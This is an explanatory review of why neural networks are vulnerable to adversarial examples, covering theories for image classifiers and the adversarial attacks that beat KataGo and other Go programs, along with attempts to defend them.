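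Real data may not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the accurate and robust one. People also recognize most attacked photographs, which suggests that much of the trade-off in networks comes from how they learn.

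The evidence from networks is mixed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks, which also fits the theory. But the largest of the robust ImageNet networks compared earlier was both the most accurate and the most robust. A trade-off at a given scale evidently doesn't prevent accuracy and robustness from both rising with scale.

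### Robust learning needs more data

A network may also fail under attack because it has seen too few examples to learn the robust solution. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose examples scatter around opposite means, θ and −θ, in *d* dimensions. Each coordinate of θ typically has a magnitude of about 1, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to *d*^(1/4).

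One labeled example is enough to classify new ones with an error rate of 1%. Any single coordinate of that example is mostly noise, but thousands of weak clues add up to a reliable answer. Under attack, the learner has to know the individual coordinates better. After *n* examples, the coordinates of its best estimate of θ have a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}$$

With few examples, the estimate stays close to zero. If all its coordinates are smaller than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. This removes everything the learner knows about the difference between the classes, so no classifier can beat guessing on average. To prevent this, *n* has to be roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√*d*. The number of examples proved necessary and the number proved sufficient differ by a logarithmic factor.

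For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs more data by a factor that grows roughly as √*d*. The value of √*d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of the usual size, but these numbers are only a rough guide because the constants are unknown. A larger network can't make up for missing data, because the result holds for every model and training method. With enough data, however, averaging the training points gives a robust classifier without any training on attacks. This makes the example unusually favorable to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, if scale includes data.

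How much extra data is needed depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied images whose pixels are all +1 or −1. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough, but only for a model that rounds. On MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, adding a rounding-like layer to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

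Their experiments with adversarial training support the explanation. A network trained on CIFAR-10 learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images. On new images, it labeled about 87% correctly without an attack, but its accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, was only 47%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did. The later gains from synthetic CIFAR-10 images also fit this pattern.

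### The law of robustness

Another possibility is that networks have been too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. An attacker with a limited budget can do little to a function whose Lipschitz constant is low. For a model with *p* parameters that fits *n* examples in *d* dimensions, they proved that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

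$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Classical theory suggests that about *n* parameters are enough to fit *n* examples. Fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that means about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. With 50,000 parameters, the lower limit on the network's Lipschitz constant is about 55 times as high as with 150 million.

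The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, and that the weights are not extremely large. It also assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. A given smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. If its Lipschitz constant is *L*, the chance that it matches all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, *p* has to be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges into the law.

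Size is necessary in this setting because a small model that fits the data cannot be smooth. A large model can be, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth solution. Even a smooth fit may be useless on new data. Bubeck and Sellke show that *n*(*d* + 1) parameters are enough to place a gentle bump on each training example, whose height matches the label. The resulting function is smooth and fits every example perfectly, but it returns zero for any input far from all of them.

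Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between smoothness, training error and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It proves that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely must have a higher loss on new attacked inputs than on attacked training inputs. This result gives another lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, proportional to *n*^(1/*d*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the number of input dimensions. In high dimensions the bound hardly grows with *n*. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 dimensions, *n*^(1/*d*) is only about 1.004. The bound does not guarantee that a larger model will be robust.

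In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved a version of the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with no limit on the weights. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, where stable predictions again need about *nd* parameters. This requirement depends on the data, though. For arbitrary distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only the weaker bound √(*n*/*p*), so about *n* parameters might sometimes be enough.

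Bubeck and Sellke estimate, in a discussion they describe as highly speculative, that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. They reduced the number of dimensions to account for regularities in natural images, largely by guesswork. The AdvXL network has about 1 billion parameters, well below that range. It also trained on many more images than the estimate assumes, and under the law, more examples require more parameters. A developer could avoid the requirement by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

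### Packing many features into few neurons

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in, a phenomenon known as superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. When there are more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, with each direction of length 1, the network reads feature *j* as

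$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference, and it is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that all push feature *j* the same way. If 200 features each overlap with *j* by 0.05, raising all of them by 0.1 changes the reading of *j* by 1, as much as fully activating *j* would. Goodfellow's arithmetic therefore also applies to features inside the network.

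Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether packing many features into fewer units makes a network vulnerable. They used a small model that represents 100 features with 20 units. When they made the features rarer in the data, the model packed them more densely and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate packed features, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less packing. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change the packing in ResNet18 directly, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability came from packing.

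In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled how tightly a network packed its features by forcing information about *k* classes through *m* dimensions. In their simplest task, when *m* equaled *k*, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size they tried. With *m* fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes. Their formula also predicted the direction of successful attacks almost exactly.

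Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a similar bottleneck into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When the bottleneck had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Superposition in the final layer therefore cannot be the main reason those attacks succeeded, though superposition in earlier layers might contribute. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

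A wider network has more dimensions for representing features, but it may also learn more features. This theory therefore predicts that a larger network will be more robust only if its number of dimensions grows faster than its number of features. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some vulnerability is unavoidable, because packing in more features than there are dimensions lets a network compute what would otherwise require a much larger one.

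### Noise that a network confidently labels as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently classifies as a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any image, so an attacker needs to change an image only slightly to make the network classify it as a cat.

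Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller regions, but even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned images, did no better than ordinary classifiers. Its regions filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a prompt of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

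The correlation between dimension and robustness is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. Robust networks usually give correct labels a probability of only 60% to 70%, so a 90% threshold is much stricter for them than for ordinary networks. The method may also overestimate the dimensions of a fragile network's regions, because noise that needs only slight adjustment keeps most of its original variety. The CLIP result is harder to dismiss, and it is evidence against the idea that enough ordinary data will solve the problem.

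### Which explanations predict improvement with scale

| Explanation | Larger network, ordinary training | More ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | No gain; larger inputs make attacks easier | No gain |
| Brittle patterns | No gain, and possibly more brittle patterns | No gain while the patterns remain predictive |
| Too little data | No gain | Gain, but the amount needed grows with dimension |
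| Law of robustness | Makes a smooth fit possible without ensuring it | Raises the number of parameters needed |
| Packed features | Gain only if dimensions outgrow features | Unclear, since more data may add features |
| Oversized class regions | No gain unless the regions shrink | No gain, judging by CLIP |

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) offers a theory that predicts improvement more directly. In its idealized model of a memory network, many training examples jointly support the correct pattern, while the most effective attack pushes the network toward just one of them. Adding examples therefore makes the network harder to fool. The paper suggests that a similar effect could explain why larger networks are often more robust, but it does not show that image classifiers work this way.

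Most of these explanations favor the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. Brittle patterns explain why ordinary training leaves large networks vulnerable, and the data and size requirements explain why adversarial training works better with more images and parameters. For the strong form to hold, real images would have to be more like Schmidt's example, in which enough ordinary data eventually produces robustness, than Tsipras's, in which no amount does.

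## How a weak Go program defeats superhuman ones

Self-play should be more likely than other ordinary kinds of training to make a system robust as a by-product. A Go program that learns by playing against itself always faces an opponent trying to beat it, so its training already resembles adversarial training. An idealized form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In their threat model, the attacker can only place stones or pass on the board, like any other player.

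### The rules behind the attacks

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, or eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group is "dead" if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board.

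A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In the scoring used here, players get a point for each of their stones and each empty point they surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Games between programs need rules that don't depend on agreement, usually the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which an empty region counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. A few stray stones can therefore cancel the points for a huge area. KataGo's version first removes only the stones that could not survive even if their owner made every remaining move.

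### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates who will win. KataGo then builds a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position per visit. On its own turns within the tree, it follows the move *c* with the highest

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

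Here *V̄*(*c*) is the average value of the positions examined after move *c*, and π(*c*) is the policy's probability for that move. *S* counts the positions examined from the current one onward, *S*(*c*) counts those that follow move *c*, and α sets how much to explore. Suppose α is 1 and *S* is 101. A move with an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 49 positions scores 0.70. Another with an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.1 and 3 positions scores 0.80, so the search tries that one next. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo favors the move with the most examined positions.

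During self-play, the policy learns to imitate the search's choices and the value learns to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating is over 600 points above the top human's, which implies it would win about 97% of games between them.

But the values in the search tree come from the same network. If the network consistently misjudges some kind of position, looking a few moves ahead mostly produces more positions it misjudges, until the search reaches the moves that expose the mistake.

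### Training an opponent for one program

The attack keeps KataGo's weights fixed and trains an adversary on games against it. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. It starts with random weights and a small network that uses about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

In self-play, a program can reasonably use its own policy to predict its opponent's moves during search. The adversary also has to predict its opponent's moves, but it does so by running the victim's network on each position where the victim would move and sampling a reply from that network's policy. This requires gray-box access to the victim. The method predicts moves almost perfectly if the victim doesn't search, but it underestimates a victim that does. A more accurate version reruns the victim's search at each of these positions,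 which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

An adversary that started as a random network would lose almost every game against the full KataGo and have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against early versions of KataGo first, and moved it to a stronger version once it won more than half its games. After it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits and raised the required win rate to 75%.

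### The passing attack and the scoring rules

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated, and then passed. KataGo passed too, ending the game. The adversary's corner counted in full, but KataGo's large empty regions counted for neither player because they touched the adversary's scattered stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. Its network predicted a win by an average of about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

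Go players objected that KataGo had really won. In the discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several commenters pointed out that people would call the scattered stones dead and award KataGo the win. One argued that KataGo's human users would want it to pass there.

A member of the research team replied that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input and had trained under the rules used in the attack. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo trained under these rules at least as often as under any others, and that they had turned off the settings that make it pass early for the convenience of human opponents.

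Another commenter objected more convincingly that the mistake belongs to the network's "intuition" and that a little search corrects it. The results support this. Even when the adversary simulated the victim's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% to 8% as the victim's search increased from 8 visits to 16. KataGo needs far more visits than that to be superhuman. The passing attack is good evidence of a flaw in the network, but we can learn little from it about KataGo as people normally use it.

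The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a new adversary to beat it.

### How the cyclic attack unfolds

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began building a small square group that any good player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with a chain of stones that formed a closed ring.

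From move 74, the adversary slowly built a second encirclement outside the ring. KataGo's ring then had enemy stones inside and outside it, and would survive only if KataGo could break out or capture some of them before the ring ran out of liberties. Until the adversary played move 189, more than a hundred moves later, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. After that, no move could save it, although the game continued for another 109 moves.

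In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so the result is rarely close. FAR.AI's *Cyclic attack* shows sample games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary wins eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and loses two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

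### Win rates, search and the cost of the attack

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from a small sample, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even the low end is a majority of games against a program that would need over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

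More search does help KataGo. An expert player on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. Those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against shallow search. The final adversary set deeper traps, and when it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

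Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia's V100 chip, or about six years on a single chip. KataGo's training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Much of the adversary's training compute went to running the victim's deep searches. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

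The adversary is clearly not a better Go player than KataGo. If it were, its wins after less training might only show that its training method was more efficient, not that KataGo had a special weakness. A novice on the research team beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It used KataGo's network to predict human replies, which may have handicapped it, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

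### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, another LessWrong post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points on the board. The network could naturally count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum to the other. This works for a chain with branches, but in a ring the total can go around and include the same liberties again. A group with five liberties might then look as if it had ten or fifteen, and seem very safe.

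To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so self-play provides little training signal for the better method. The faulty method would resemble the brittle patterns in image classifiers, since it gives the right answer in almost all positions except those an attacker steers the game toward. More self-play of the same kind would rarely correct the error.

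Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring while keeping the other important features made the error disappear. Wang and colleagues found the same when they changed the color of a single stone, which barely affected the true score but greatly changed the evaluation by many versions of KataGo. These tests show that the ring causes the error, but not that the network counts liberties in the way Wu suggests. Researchers later also beat a Go program built on a transformer, so the problem is not limited to convolutional networks.

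### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still simulated KataGo's replies rather than theirs. These win rates are low, but someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250 players.

One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took the low win rates as a sign that the flaw was mainly KataGo's, but withdrew the point after hearing more evidence. Wu had entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and reported that they "all very massively misevaluate" rings, just as KataGo does. The programs tend to play different moves, which may make rings easier or harder to set up, but Wu thought the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had trained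 only against KataGo.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. Without computer help during play, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. KataGo and Leela Zero also lost to Pelrine when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt in the same way, without access to the programs' networks.

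### Whether these programs are still superhuman

Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, later called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated" (FAR.AI, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, 2023). After Pelrine's wins, a LessWrong post appeared titled *Go has been un-solved*. Commenters objected that solving a game means working out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go, and the author renamed the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Commenters also argued about who had really beaten KataGo.

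One commenter argued that people deserve only part of the credit, because a program had used a large amount of computation to find the strategy they followed. If someone found a winning trick by querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. Another commenter replied that anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found.

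The comparison with Carlsen is fair as far as preparation goes, but a human champion who lost to a trick would study the game and adjust, while KataGo's weights stay fixed between games. KataGo also missed a danger that near-beginners could have spotted. Still, nobody has been able to search a human champion's play for weaknesses in this way, so there is no worst-case human score to compare with KataGo's.

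In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the research, calls the programs "typically superhuman", while Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Ratings cannot show this difference between average and worst-case performance because they are based on the assumption that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will beat the third. On that assumption, an adversary ranked at 17 kyu should almost never win a game against KataGo.

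## Three attempts to make Go programs robust

The programs that lost to cyclic attacks had trained only to win at Go, and nobody had tried to make them hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to do so. Go should be a favorable case for defenders, because an attacker can choose only among a few hundred legal moves each turn, the game is adversarial by nature, and KataGo's average play is far above human level. A perfect player would also be the hardest to exploit, so Go doesn't require the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved for some classifiers. The defenders also knew which weakness to fix first, and a person can teach a novice to avoid it.

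### Measuring robustness in a game

Research on images can define robustness using a limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel. Go has no such limit, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three other measures.

A program is "human-robust" if it doesn't lose games that an ordinary player could have saved. In the test for this, a hypothetical all-knowing observer picks moments when a person takes over from the program. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. "Intentionally" rules out lucky accidents, such as a beginner wasting moves to capture stones that are already dead and happening to remove ones that an attacker needs later.

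The second measure, training-compute robustness, is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program π, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T}\big\{\,C(T)\;:\;\Pr[\pi_T\ \text{beats}\ \pi]\ge 1-p\,\big\}$$

where *T* is a way of training an attacker π_T, *C*(*T*) is the compute it takes, and the attacker may not use more compute per move than π. Experiments can only give an upper bound, because someone may always find a cheaper attack. One upper bound needs no experiment. A copy of π wins half its games against π, so at *p* = 0.5 the cost can never exceed what it took to train π.

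Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself. If it needs more than that to beat an attacker that loses to amateurs, search is an inefficient way to correct its mistakes.

### Training on cyclic positions

In the first attempt, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, beginning in December 2022. They added more positions as online players found new kinds of rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

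Tseng and colleagues attacked a network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They started one attacker from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, hoping it would find something new. It found the "gift" attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider this network superhuman. The attacker used 6% as much training compute as KataGo.

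In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The blunder is strange because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule, and a person could defend by not offering it. The attack is also much less effective when KataGo searches with high visit counts.

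Cyclic attacks also still worked. Another attacker, made by further training the one that Wang and colleagues had used, won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer kinds of ring worked against the defense, so the attacker had to be more precise.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attacker had lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its new training took 293 GPU-days on V100 chips, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the network it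 beat. Its win rate was still rising when training stopped.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the network now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Fights between groups can vary in how many liberties the groups have, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are and how many groups are involved. Hand-made examples can cover most of these combinations, but an attacker needs only one that the examples don't cover.

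### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo could learn to resist any particular attack, so Tseng and colleagues next tried to train it against successive attacks until no new ones could be found. They trained the 2022 KataGo network to beat the original adversary, which had previously defeated it. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated the cycle until the defender had completed nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

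In each round, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it could still beat the earlier attackers. However, it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that played terribly. Finding the attacks was much slower. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the defender's 282. Several attackers made so little progress that they never trained against a defender using more than 64 visits, so the defender may have learned little from them.

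After the ninth round of defense, the researchers trained the attacker once more. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training compute, including all earlier rounds, was 26% of the defender's.

They also trained an attacker that had never seen the intermediate defenders, again starting from the early version that didn't use rings. It rediscovered rings and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with just under 5% of the defender's compute. In a typical game, the attacker leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while KataGo forms a long ring, parts of which connect only across small gaps. The attacker finally threatens to cut through one of the gaps. KataGo could capture any of several stones and be safe, but instead it fills the gap. This uses up the ring's last liberty, and KataGo loses the whole ring.

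This attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. Another, which began its games by passing several times, also did well at 512 visits and badly at 4,096. But the ninth-round attacker shows that the defender is still vulnerable when it searches deeply. A stalled attacker also isn't good evidence of safety, because the original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

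Over the nine rounds, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who could beat one version could almost certainly beat them all, but what the network learned about one version carried over poorly to the next.

The defense also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of games against the final defender. Perfect play may not require a trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness. The games against attackers may not be the only cause of the decline, because the extra training differed from KataGo's usual program in several other ways.

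### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had traced KataGo's trouble with rings to the way a convolutional network passes information between neighboring points. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from patches anywhere. If convolution caused the problem, a transformer should do better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, using rings with small groups inside them on crowded boards. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information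 has much less distance to travel.

Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. The transformer was weaker than KataGo and had only 16 layers. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to judge rings correctly.

### What the attacks cost

In every match below, the attacker used 600 visits per move. "New training" leaves out whatever the attacker inherited from an earlier one.

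| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of defender's | New training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no defense) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 2,223 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | about 1,700 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 293 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 1,005 |
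| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% | 1,237 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 409 |

Most of the defender's compute went into learning to play Go rather than learning to resist attacks. Of the 28,296 GPU-days behind the nine-round defender, 21,681 went into the original KataGo network. The remaining 6,615 went into hardening it, which included finding the attacks. The separately trained attacker used 5% as much compute as the defender overall and about 21% as much as the hardening alone, so the attack still took much less compute than the defense.

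The transformer's 467% is misleading in the other direction. Most of the attacker's compute came from the original adversary's training against KataGo, and the new training used about 73% as much compute as training the transformer. The percentage is high because the transformer took little compute to train. It doesn't show that the transformer was robust, since anyone could use another 563 GPU-days to train a second one that would beat it half the time.

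The defenses did make each trained defender very hard to beat with the attacks it had already seen, and they made extra search more effective. The original adversary still won most of its games when the 2022 network used 10 million visits, while the best attackers against the defended KataGo networks won only about half of theirs at 65,536 visits. Extra search helped about as much as one would want against the gift attack and the separately trained cyclic attack, but the defenders still needed more of it to beat the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves.

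None of the defended programs was human-robust. An amateur could stop the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger. A human expert also learned to carry out several of the new attacks without a computer's help.

### ResTNet's partial defense

Mixing convolutional and transformer networks may work better than replacing one with the other. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated convolutional blocks, which pick out local shapes, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board. A later version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested various arrangements on a 9-by-9 board against four KataGo networks. The best arrangement, which repeated two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, won 60.8% of games, compared with 54.6%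 for a purely convolutional network and 39.9% for a pure transformer.

The full-sized board experiment used two ten-block networks trained on a million games between strong amateurs. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.44% of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.91% of its 720 games against the mixed network. The improvement varied by position, with the mixed network never losing from one position and losing half its games from another.

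The researchers also had both networks predict who would end up owning each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. In the ring positions, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of about 1, so the convolutional network was mostly confidently wrong. The mixed network was much better but still unreliable, since on average it was only about as accurate as predicting 0 everywhere.

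The adversary in these games had been trained to beat KataGo, and nobody retrained it against ResTNet. Wu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other types of attack might still work, but a retrained cyclic attack is the more obvious concern. Tseng's transformer lost only 2.5% of full games to the original adversary but 78% to a retrained one, although it was searching far more deeply. ResTNet's test was harder in one respect, because its games began with the ring already in place. Even so, the result shows only that ResTNet handles known rings better than a similar convolutional network.

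### Self-play as the remaining suspect

With convolution largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program in self-play plays only against itself, so its opponent has the same blind spots. If the program misjudges a ring as safe, its opponent does too and has no reason to attack it, so the error survives millions of games. The vulnerable programs whose methods are public all learned in roughly this way.

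This explanation is plausible, but two results suggest it is incomplete. The nine-round defender played almost a fifth of its extra games against opponents that exploited rings, and it still failed to learn a general rule. The convolutional network in the ResTNet experiments also lost most of its games from ring positions, although it had learned from human games instead of self-play. It was a much weaker program, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network can acquire this weakness without self-play, perhaps because rings are also rare in human games.

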